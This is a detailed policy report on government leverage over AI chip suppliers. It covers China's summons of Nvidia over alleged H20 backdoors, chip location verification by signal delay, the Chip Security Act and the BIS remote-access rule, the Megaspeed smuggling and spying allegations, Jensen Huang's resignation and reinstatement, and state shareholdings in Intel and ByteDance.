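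The H20 is a weaker chip that Nvidia made to comply with American export rules. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 but relented in July, and later arranged to take a share of the revenue. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced in Beijing that sales would resume. On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security warned on social media that foreign manufacturers might have built backdoors into their chips, and suggested that people in sensitive posts use domestic ones. Two days later, the White House published an AI Action Plan that proposed exploring location verification to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern". The Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July.

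### What the regulator alleged

Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's notice. In it, the regulator asserted that Nvidia's chips had serious security problems, that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking features, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was "already mature". It therefore required Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to submit supporting documents.

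The notice contained no technical evidence. The regulator did not name the experts, describe a test on an H20, or identify any code or circuit that could locate the chip or switch it off. It also did not explain why the technology being mature meant that it was in the H20, since a company can know how to build a function without including it in every product.

The experts may have been those in the American coverage of Foster's plan. Foster told Reuters that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that much of it was already built into Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed. TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* went further, reporting his view that Nvidia could already determine where its high-performance chips were. The claim about tracking therefore had some basis in what Americans were saying, but the claim about remote shutdown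 had less, since Foster was proposing that regulators require such a function.

Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely, according to Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*. If true, this rules out both remote shutdown and spying. It is less clear that it rules out location reporting, because a chip that only responds to location queries does not give anyone access or control.

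Later events offer weak evidence on that point. In December 2025, TRT World reported that Nvidia had developed location software but not yet released it. It said the software would probably appear first on the newer Blackwell chips, and that Nvidia was still exploring ways to support the Hopper generation, which includes the H20. Nvidia is therefore unlikely to have had a finished location service running on Hopper chips in China five months earlier. This does not rule out a hidden function that Nvidia never meant to sell.

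China also had reasons to make the accusation even if it was false. American officials had said publicly that the H20 was not an advanced chip and that selling it could slow the growth of Huawei, which makes competing AI chips. According to Geopolitechs, these remarks increased Chinese scepticism about the H20. The summons was not itself a penalty, and the likely fines were at most 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. A formal security review could do far more damage. After the American memory-chip maker Micron failed one in 2023, some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products. In August 2025, Bloomberg reported that the authorities had urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work.

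### Location, shutdown and backdoors

The regulator conflated three functions that would affect a customer quite differently. Location verification lets somebody check roughly where a chip is, while the chip keeps working and its data stays unreadable to the checker. Remote disabling lets somebody shut a chip down or block it from starting, which could put the owner's entire data centre out of use without exposing any of its secrets.

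Unlike a location check or a shutdown function, a backdoor is by definition hidden from the user, and it could do almost anything, including locating or disabling a chip. A location check would be a backdoor if Nvidia hid it from its customers. A shutdown function described in the sales contract would not be one, though a customer might have more to fear from it than from the hidden location check.

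A foreign government could understandably worry that location checks would lead to remote disabling. If a chip already has to contact a server to show where it is, an engineer could change its software so that it stops working whenever the server does not reply. Foster wants something close to this. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), the stricter bill he plans for 2027 would require each advanced processor to have an operating licence and verify it before connecting. China therefore had good grounds to suspect that some American lawmakers wanted remote disabling, but that is only an inference about future chips.

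### How signal delay locates a chip

The best-known way to check a chip's location is to have a server at a known place send it a message over the internet and measure how long the reply takes.

Light crosses optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent its message, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds in each direction, so the chip is at most 5 × 200 = 1,000 km away. In general:

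maximum distance in km = 100 × round trip in milliseconds

The chip is usually much closer than this maximum because cables do not run in straight lines and both the network equipment and the chip take time to respond.

If Nvidia has sold a chip to a data centre in Malaysia and the server is in Singapore, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. That area includes all of peninsular Malaysia but none of mainland China. Shenzhen, for example, is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a signal would need at least 26 milliseconds to get there and back. Tim Fist, a former engineer cited by TechSpot, says the method can show which country a chip is in. It would have to be more precise near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a reply to a server there would have to arrive within 1.4 milliseconds to prove that a chip was still in Vietnam.

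A quick reply can prove that a chip is in a permitted area, because no signal travels faster than light and a smuggler therefore can't make a distant chip seem close. If the reply to the server in Singapore takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,000 km away, within a circle that includes both Malaysia and southern China. A delay like this proves very little, because anyone can slow down a reply, and the cause may be smuggling, a congested network or a slow firewall.

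Congress has tried to deal with this by making unclear results reportable. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would require a report whenever the checks "fail to confirm" that a chip has not gone to a prohibited destination, after a reasonable time for repairs (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). This would draw attention to smugglers who delayed the replies, but also to honest data centres with poor connections. Putting more servers close to customers would reduce the false alarms.

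Timing alone also doesn't show which machine is replying. A smuggler could send the chips to China and leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to answer for them. Attestation is meant to prevent this. Each chip proves its identity by using a secret cryptographic key to sign a fresh random number from the server. The computer in Malaysia would have to forward the number to China and wait for the signature, and the extra delay would show that something was wrong. But if someone extracted the key from a chip, the computer could sign the number itself. Signing also takes time, and every extra millisecond widens the circle by 100 km.

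The result also depends on who runs the servers. Nvidia runs them in the system TRT World describes. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed rewrite of the bill from July 2025, mentions a "trusted, landmark server" but doesn't specify who would run it. The operator learns when each chip is online and roughly where it is. If the operator is American, the US government could probably obtain these records without the customer knowing. A foreign customer might prefer a server run by its own government, but American officials would then have to trust that nobody had moved it, because the calculation only works if they know where the server is.

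### Trackers in server shipments

Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers. Its unnamed sources included people who worked in the server supply chain. They described trackers in shipments from the American server makers Dell and Super Micro that contained Nvidia and AMD chips. The authorities chose shipments they thought were at high risk of being illegally diverted to China.

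The trackers were usually in the packaging. In one 2024 case, two sources described large trackers on the boxes in a shipment of Dell servers, and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and inside the servers. None of the sources described a tracker inside a chip.

These operations typically involve the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, and may also involve the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations. Investigators can act under a court order or, in some cases, on administrative authority. The technique dates back to at least 1985, when customs officers intercepted a shipment from Hughes Aircraft at a Houston airport and installed a tracking device.

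It is less clear who knew about the recent trackers. According to Reuters, investigators sometimes ask for the consent of a company that is not under suspicion, but they can also act without its knowledge. Dell said it was not aware of a government initiative to put trackers in its shipments. The supply-chain sources did not know who had installed the devices or where along the route. Some resellers evidently knew to look for them, because one source had seen images of people removing trackers from Dell and Super Micro servers.

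If the report is accurate, this was covert state action aimed at particular shipments, without the buyers' consent. But it didn't require leverage over Nvidia or any change to its products. Such a tracker shows where a box has gone but can't read what a server computes. It would also have been little use in legal H20 sales, since the buyers were already in China.

Officials who can open a shipment to hide a tracker can also install something worse. A leaked NSA document from 2010, published in 2014, describes staff intercepting shipments of network equipment and installing implants that gave the agency access to the buyers' networks. This could be done without the manufacturer's knowledge. A supplier's honest denial therefore covers only the product as it left the factory, and a cautious customer would also want to check what happened to it in transit.

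### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia openly offers its software, Fleet Intelligence, which began in December 2025 as an optional service that helps data centres monitor the condition of their chips. Customers install it themselves. It uses the security features of recent chips and measures the delay to Nvidia's servers to estimate where each chip is. Nvidia said it planned to publish the source code of the part that runs on customers' machines, so that they could check what it collects.

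On 30 November 2026, Nvidia made the tool compulsory for overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI, known as neoclouds. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that they will have to use it to verify which chips they have and where those chips are, so that the Commerce Department can audit them. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre processors. Nvidia also said it would inspect customers' sites after delivery.

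The announcement came while Nvidia was under heavy political pressure over Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer that American authorities were investigating for alleged smuggling. Nvidia had previously said that it did not "install secret tracking devices" in its products, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. Fleet Intelligence is consistent with that statement because it isn't secret. But a neocloud that wants Nvidia's chips can no longer refuse it, and the results are now meant for a government as well as the customer. Businesses that rent the neocloud's computers may not know about the arrangement unless the neocloud tells them.

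### The argument over mandatory functions

Supporters of the Chip Security Act argue that paperwork and occasional inspections cannot stop smuggling. *Action Alert* (2026), published by FDD Action, a group campaigning for the bill, cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of controlled Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. BIS has too few staff to trace so many chips. Cotton's bill also offers exporters an incentive, because better tracking could let the government approve larger shipments and ease some controls.

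Nvidia made its main public argument against mandatory functions in a blog post in August 2025, a few days after the summons. Its chief security officer, David Reber, compared proposals for kill switches and backdoors to the Clipper chip, a 1993 scheme to give officials a spare key to encrypted calls. The scheme collapsed after security researchers found flaws in the chip and customers lost confidence in it. Reber argued that any access built in for one government is also a weakness that others can exploit. He accepted optional software, such as "find my phone" features, because the user controls it.

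An intruder took over the Dual EC trapdoor in Juniper's firewalls, which is good evidence for the general warning. The Clipper comparison fits some proposals much better than others. A Clipper key let officials decrypt conversations, while a location check reveals a rough distance and no customer data. The Clipper chip's best-known flaw, which Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users evade the government's access while still using the encryption. This is more like a smuggler defeating a location check than a hacker breaking in. The comparison fits Foster's operating licences better, because someone who stole the power to refuse licences could shut down data centres.

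Supporters reply that a disclosed check with a limited purpose is not a backdoor. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American campaign group, points out that chips already send out a lot of temperature and power data, and says that adding a location check in software would require little technical change. In the July 2025 draft, lawmakers added a clause that nothing in the act directs the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that limits where a chip can run, a kill switch, or anything that undermines a chip's cybersecurity. That clause would not stop Commerce from asking for such functions under another power.

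Disclosing the location software answers the charge of secrecy, but the software may still be unsafe. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a compulsory location feature could compromise the systems that the chips power. That concern is reasonable for any program that must run on a sensitive machine and communicate with an outside server. A military laboratory that keeps its computers off the internet could not use such a system, so it would need the Commerce Department to accept inspections instead, which later versions of the bill allow.

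The chip industry has also questioned whether tracking would work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's representatives apparently took a different view in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster told MIT Technology Review that they had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Two weeks later, the company decided to make its own tool compulsory, which suggests that Foster was right about feasibility but doesn't show how well the tool would withstand a determined smuggler.

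The commercial objection is harder to test. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026), by a former congressman, compares the bill to a 1998 law he voted for, which put American satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He fears that AI customers will likewise avoid American chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. But Chinese officials were also discouraging purchases of American chips in that period, so the figures can't show how much of the growth came from American restrictions, let alone from a tracking requirement that was not yet in force.

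### The bill in December 2026

Congress has made the bill more flexible since 2025. The July 2025 draft listed several mechanisms the Commerce Department could require, including inspections at the customer's site, certifications by an American company that controls the chips, and location checks based on signal delay. It also extended the deadline from 180 days to a year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 on 26 March 2026 to approve a version with the same deadline, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*.

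Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, rightly points out that a dishonest data centre might have time to bring in borrowed chips, or move incriminating ones out, before inspectors arrive. The committee's text calls the inspections "periodic" but does not require them to be random. A signal check can take place at any moment. According to Infobae, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, concluded in September 2026 that signal checks were also the cheapest option.

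Senators included the bill in their version of the annual defence authorisation act. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that, by 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to keep it in the final text with few changes. Congress had not yet passed the package, but it has passed a defence authorisation act every year for decades. Eastland describes the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring, so even if the bill passes, it might not require every exported chip to report its position. It would not give anyone a way to switch off a diverted chip.

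### The November 2026 rule on end users

A prohibited customer can rent a chip over the internet while the chip stays where its export licence says it should be. In Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, Chinese technology companies lease about 65 percent of data-centre capacity, according to an S&P Global report cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. Location verification would show that the chips there had not moved, but not who was using them.

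On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule aimed at this kind of remote access. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another restricted country. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it processes. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between them.

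Suppliers must therefore find out who is using the data centres they sell to. BIS expects them to keep records of a data centre's checks on its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns those customers. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A foreign data centre that begins providing restricted access after installing its chips needs permission from BIS for those chips, and one that was already providing such access before the rule has 90 days to get a licence.

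The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the US government considers at higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they meet monthly reporting requirements. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia stopped shipments to all of these countries except Brazil, and warned neoclouds to keep their Chinese clients to 49 percent.

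The rule that creates this leverage is public, but a data centre's tenants may not know what the operator has told an American chip supplier about their ownership, or whether the supplier has shared that information with the US government.

The rule may also exceed the department's powers. BIS previously advised that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it assumed it needed new authority from Congress, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The House passed that bill in January 2026, but it stalled in the Senate. Nvidia says it will apply the new rule worldwide and supports legislation to give the rule an explicit legal basis.

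## Megaspeed: suspected Chinese influence on Nvidia through a customer

BIS released its end-user rule in November 2026, during a scandal over one of Nvidia's data-centre customers. Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based cloud company, had bought billions of dollars' worth of equipment containing Nvidia chips, and American authorities were investigating whether it had illegally sent chips to China. American officials had also told reporters that Alice Huang, a former head of the company, worked for Chinese intelligence and had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation).

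Neither allegation has been publicly proved. In a joint statement in November, the Justice and Commerce Departments described their investigation but announced no charges against Megaspeed or Alice Huang, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. China calls the spying accusations "groundless", and Megaspeed says its business is lawful. If the allegations are true, a foreign state used the procurement route to get close to a supplier it neither owned nor governed.

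### Megaspeed's purchases and the investigations

Megaspeed separated from a Chinese gaming company in 2023, according to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of a 2025 New York Times investigation. HeadTopics' *Alice Huang and Nvidia Chips* reports that Alice Huang restructured a company backed by wealthy Shanghai investors and created Megaspeed through a Singaporean shell company. Four days after it changed ownership, Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner, which gave it access to chips that Chinese companies were barred from buying.

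Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate bought at least $4.8 billion of AI equipment containing Nvidia chips between June 2024 and February 2026, according to trade records cited in Financial Express' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls Megaspeed ties 'Normal' after spy allegations*. Megaspeed put chips in data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that apparently served customers in China over the internet. *מסמך מודיעיני סודי חושף*, from the Israeli news site ynet, names the Chinese technology company Alibaba as one of those customers.

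Large purchases are not in themselves evidence of smuggling, because a rental business would also place big orders. Before the November rule, a Singaporean company could install chips in Malaysia and rent them to Chinese customers without obviously breaking American law, but it needed a licence to ship the chips to China. Investigators therefore had to find out whether the chips were still where Megaspeed had said they would be.

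In September 2024 a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia. Three people familiar with the inspections told the New York Times that American officials worried that some Nvidia equipment, still in its original boxes, could be shipped elsewhere once the inspector left. The officials also suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but they had no conclusive evidence. A data centre still being fitted out would also have had unopened boxes.

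Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had itself examined every site where Megaspeed had installed Nvidia processors and had counted them all. Such a count shows where the chips were at the time, but not where they went afterwards. At a Senate hearing in December, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying about the count (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She said Megaspeed's chips were "reportedly popping up illegally" in data centres, and mentioned a project in Shanghai.

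In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took charge of the criminal investigation. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out that neither department explained why Nvidia had stopped selling to the company. Nvidia may have found something wrong, or it may have wanted to avoid a customer under investigation.

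The trade records run for eight months after Nvidia's ban. They cover equipment containing Nvidia chips, which customers can also buy from server makers, so the ban may not have cut off the supply. The published total does not show how much of the equipment the affiliate bought after June 2025.

Singapore is investigating whether Megaspeed made false declarations about its server purchases and whether servers it shipped to Malaysia went on to another country. The Korea Times reported that the authorities released Alice Huang after not finding enough evidence to charge her, but barred her from returning. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore does not enforce American export controls but does not want companies to use the country to get around them.

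On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and several companies linked to it to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. American exporters now need a licence to supply them, and the department will probably refuse to grant one. The listing was an administrative decision, so the department did not have to prove in court that Megaspeed had smuggled anything.

### Who controlled the customer

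It is unclear who controlled Megaspeed. Mint's *Who is Alice Huang?* reports that corporate records listed Huang as managing director for the first eight months, before the company removed her from that role in its paperwork. She has reportedly also called herself its chief executive, and the American departments gave her the same title when describing the 2025 interview. UA.News' *US adds chip company Megaspeed to trade blacklist*, which draws on Reuters, calls her the controlling shareholder. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025, but she could have kept her shares, so her departure does not settle who controls the company now.

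Lenders can have influence too. In 2024 Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, lent money to Megaspeed through a Malaysian company, Speedmatrix, according to a Financial Times report cited in *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Speedmatrix pledged its entire business as collateral. It had about $2.14 billion in assets at the end of that year, and its filings do not disclose the size of Apex's claim on them. Such a lender does not appear in the share register, but it could gain a great deal of power over a borrower that fell behind on its payments.

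The loan may also have an ordinary commercial explanation, since Alibaba would have had reason to help pay for the data centre if it wanted to rent computing power in Malaysia. The Commerce Department put Apex on the Entity List together with Megaspeed. Alibaba called this "erroneous", said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and promised to challenge the decision.

The investors behind Megaspeed had links to Chinese data centres, the government and the defence industry, according to HeadTopics. ynet reports financial ties between the investor network and CETC, one of China's largest makers of military technology. Such ties are common among large Chinese investors and do not show that CETC or the Chinese government gave Megaspeed orders.

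A supplier that checked only the name on the purchase order might have seen a Malaysian buyer with a Singaporean parent and missed the lender, the investors and the people renting the computers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly asked whether Nvidia knew its client, and said the company had been selling to "obviously pass-through shell companies". Two House committees questioned Jensen Huang under oath on 1 December. According to the Republican summary in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he did not know or recall whether Megaspeed had any subsidiaries or what checks Nvidia had made on it. He said his general counsel, Tim Teter, was responsible for checking customers.

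The new end-user rule might not have solved this problem. Its headquarters test would cover a Chinese company renting through a foreign subsidiary, but could fail to cover one that controlled a foreign firm through a loan.

### The allegation that Alice Huang was recruited

In late October 2026, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang reportedly targeted in Chinese spy plot*, by Swan, Haberman and colleagues for the New York Times, reported that American officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset who passed information to Beijing. Its anonymous sources had been briefed on classified surveillance of her, which also revealed her close relationship with Jensen Huang. They said President Trump learned of the findings about a year before the article appeared and chose not to act on them. American officials reportedly believed that Jensen Huang did not know about her alleged intelligence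 work.

CNN reported on 13 November that intercepted communications indicated an affair between the two, and that this prompted Secretary of State Marco Rubio to circulate a classified memo to senior officials. According to a memo described by ynet, China's intelligence service recruited Alice Huang to collect information about Nvidia's AI chips and to influence the company's export policy. Because the memo is classified, outsiders cannot tell how much of it reports what she said or did and how much is analysts' judgement.

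MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* says CNN reported that officials disagreed about whether Chinese intelligence had recruited her. Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had not concluded whether she was a spy. This appears to conflict with the New York Times report that officials had already concluded she was an intelligence asset. Reuters could not independently verify that claim. One possible explanation is that an intelligence agency made a judgement that the Justice Department was not ready to adopt, since prosecutors need evidence that will stand up in court.

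The Wall Street Journal reported that authorities in Singapore and Taiwan had separately investigated her connections to China and monitored her movements. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs contradicted this on 31 October, saying that neither the government nor its officials had expressed the concerns the newspaper attributed to them, and that Singapore had not investigated any alleged ties between her and Chinese intelligence. Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed therefore does not independently support the spying allegation.

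The Chinese embassy in Washington accused those behind the story of peddling a "Chinese spy narrative". Megaspeed said its "current leadership" took the matter extremely seriously and had hired outside lawyers to investigate. Alice Huang did not respond to a request for comment, and Reuters could not establish where she was.

Jensen Huang told the House committees that he had not believed she was a spy. He also said the US government had never given him a defensive briefing, which is a warning that a foreign intelligence service may be targeting someone. Swan and colleagues had reported the same from their own sources. It seems odd that officials who thought a foreign agent was close to the head of Nvidia would not warn him. They may have doubted the evidence or feared that a warning would reach her and end the surveillance. The spying claim remains an official allegation that the public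 knows mostly through unnamed sources.

### What China could have gained

If the allegation is true, China could have gained information, chips, better treatment for Megaspeed as a customer, or influence over export policy. The evidence for each is quite different, and China could have made some of these gains without a spy.

There is evidence that Alice Huang had an opportunity to obtain confidential business information. According to the Republican summary of Jensen Huang's testimony, at least once in China she had unmonitored access to his phone and computer, which held such information. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, gave a similar account in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). He added that Jensen Huang had said he "had no reason to believe that anything was done or taken".

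The Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang also said he did not believe he had ever given her confidential information. That doesn't rule out a leak, because someone can copy files from an unattended phone without its owner giving them anything. Nvidia says that customers like Megaspeed receive ordinary business information and no trade secrets. American officials were also concerned that Huang might have known what Trump was thinking about chip exports, which would interest Beijing more than a product plan. They have not published anything that she allegedly passed on.

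The evidence for chip supply is much stronger, because the purchases appear in trade records and Chinese customers apparently used the computers. But a company seeking a profit would have done the same without instructions from Beijing. China could also buy some American chips openly. The Commerce Department approved sales of about 880,000 less advanced chips to Chinese buyers, and the Pentagon says some of those buyers have ties to the Chinese military.

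Whether Megaspeed also smuggled chips into China is still disputed. Jensen Huang said that to the best of his knowledge it had not. In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He changed his position in the December interview, but accounts of what he conceded differ. Republicans say he acknowledged seeing reports of smuggling and did not deny it. According to WXXI News, Meeks said Huang did not specifically say Nvidia chips were involved. But in a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Marathon Interview With Lawmakers*, Meeks said Huang had admitted that "some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China". Huang does not admit in any of these accounts that Megaspeed was responsible.

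Nvidia granted Megaspeed partner status, but it is unclear why. HeadTopics says that Alice Huang's relationship with Jensen Huang "appeared to smooth the way". The Financial Times reported that Megaspeed used its relationship with Alibaba to get the status. Nvidia says Megaspeed was like any other customer in the region, and Jensen Huang told lawmakers that he had met Alice Huang through his sales team and that their relationship did not overlap with business.

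Four days is a suspiciously short time to approve a new partner, although Nvidia could have been considering the application for months before the change of ownership. The two Huangs were photographed together in Singapore in December 2023, but nobody has established publicly when they first met or when, if ever, Chinese intelligence recruited her. Nvidia's records of the application might show who recommended Megaspeed and whether anyone objected.

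The claim of influence over export policy has the least evidence behind it. The reported memo describes this influence as a goal of Chinese intelligence, which does not show that it was achieved. Jensen Huang has argued against strict controls. On an earnings call in 2025 he complained that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry", and he says that keeping American companies out only strengthens their Chinese rivals. But the head of a company that wants to sell to China would probably say this whether or not he had met Alice Huang, so his lobbying is very weak evidence that she influenced him. A change of position that hurt Nvidia and helped China would be much stronger evidence.

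The scandal may have set back Chinese access to chips. ynet reports that pressure from Congress stopped a plan to let Nvidia sell its flagship chips to China in return for a 25 percent commission to the US government.

### The resignation and the White House

Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, four days after he told employees in a message that he had been unfaithful to his wife and would cooperate with an independent investigation by Nvidia into the security concerns. The company made its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, interim chief executive. On 23 November the board gave him his job back.

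The US government had intervened on his behalf during those eleven days. Trump lobbied for his return and later told CNBC that board members had been easy to convince once Nvidia's share price began to fall. Vice President JD Vance called the board to urge his reinstatement and said the government did not see him as a security risk, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Jensen Huang denies that the president pressured the board.

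The basis for Vance's assurance is unclear. The attorney general had said investigators had not decided whether Alice Huang was a spy. Jensen Huang testified that federal investigators had not questioned anyone from Nvidia about his situation, according to Meeks's account in WSVN's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang faces a widening inquiry as livid lawmakers demand answers*. On 2 December Rubio repeated his call for a full investigation into how restricted chips might have reached China.

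This is much better evidence of state leverage than anything published about China's role, because the president described it himself. The White House asked Nvidia's board to bring back a chief executive who had resigned, and the board did, although the White House owned no special shares and issued no legal order. The calls may not have decided the matter, since the directors may have had their own reasons, such as the falling share price. Governance experts told CBS News that the decision undermined the board's credibility (CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said*).

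Nvidia also had good reason to keep the administration happy, since the Commerce Department decides which chips it can sell to China. Jensen Huang testified that the White House had asked for a donation to its new ballroom, and that he considered it an honour to contribute. Nvidia reportedly gave $25 million. Huang also said the White House had given him guidance before his testimony, including a reminder to be "thoughtful" in his answers. The committees received a copy of the White House's memo. The White House said it had not told him to claim executive privilege, which would have let him avoid some questions.

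Most of this pressure was public at the time or within weeks, so it was not covert in the way that Crypto AG's ownership was. A foreign customer of Nvidia could read about Vance's call in the newspaper, but not the messages between Jensen Huang and Trump. Congress may not be able to recover those messages either, because Huang said he had routinely deleted such messages. He has promised to keep them from now on.

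The committees questioned Huang for nearly twelve hours on 1 December, but much remained unanswered. The committees' Republican chairmen counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know" when they published the transcript three days later (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026). The committees questioned Teter on 2 December.

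Jensen Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He said he had not believed that Megaspeed was sending chips to China, but that recent news reports raised new questions and he wanted a thorough investigation, according to TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, "karmaşık ve geniş" tedarik zincirinin, çip kaçakçılığına zemin hazırladığını*. He said Nvidia would keep examining the matter and cooperate with official investigations. Nvidia's board has set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls, and the company's head of security will report directly to Huang.

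Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to give a transcribed interview on 17 December. His department both approved chip sales to China and opened the Megaspeed investigation. Meeks, who is in line to chair the House Foreign Affairs Committee when Democrats take control in January, says he also wants to hear from Rubio and Nvidia's board members.

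## Governments as shareholders in AI and chip firms

Several governments have bought or discussed stakes in AI suppliers, on very different terms. The US government holds about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel's stock but has promised to vote as the board recommends on almost everything. *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that when Nvidia announced Jensen Huang's return, it said input from senior American officials had given its board confidence that he posed no national security risk. The officials did not need shares for the board to consider their views.

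### The rights behind a shareholding

A share usually gives its owner a vote on who sits on the board and on major changes such as a merger. Shareholders don't vote on how a chip works or how a model answers questions. Executives make those decisions, and the board can replace the executives. A few percent of the votes therefore gives a state only indirect influence over the product.

A board seat gives a government shareholder a director who reads confidential papers, questions executives and hears about plans long before customers do. Some investors instead negotiate information rights, which oblige the company to send them forecasts or technical plans. Such access would suit an intelligence service well because it doesn't change the product, so customers have nothing to notice.

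A veto lets its holder block particular decisions without winning a vote. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the US government received a single "golden share". It represents almost none of the company's value, but it lets the president stop U.S. Steel from moving its headquarters or shifting production abroad.

The prospect of further investment can give shareholders influence that appears in no contract. A company that has to raise capital every year has reason to please its current investors, including those with no formal rights. Frontier AI developers are in this position. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and was seeking at least $30 billion more by October, according to Bloomberg News' *OpenAI in US$30 billion round talks with UAE funds, BlackRock* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski argue that few other industries would tolerate the ratio of debt to income at most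 of these companies.

### One percent of a ByteDance subsidiary and ten percent of Intel

Chinese authorities sometimes take a special management share in an internet company, typically a 1 percent holding that carries unusual rights such as a board seat. The best-known example is at ByteDance, which runs the video app Douyin and develops the Doubao AI models. In April 2021, a company owned by Chinese state bodies bought 1 percent of one of ByteDance's main subsidiaries in Beijing and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors, Reuters reported that August. The buyer's owners include a fund backed by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the regulator that later summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip. TikTok, then ByteDance's international app, said the subsidiary needed the arrangement to get a Chinese news licence and that the arrangement had no bearing on business outside China.

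One director cannot outvote the other two, but this one attends the meetings, reads the papers and can tell colleagues how the regulator would react to a plan. The other directors know that the regulator can make trouble for the company's apps.

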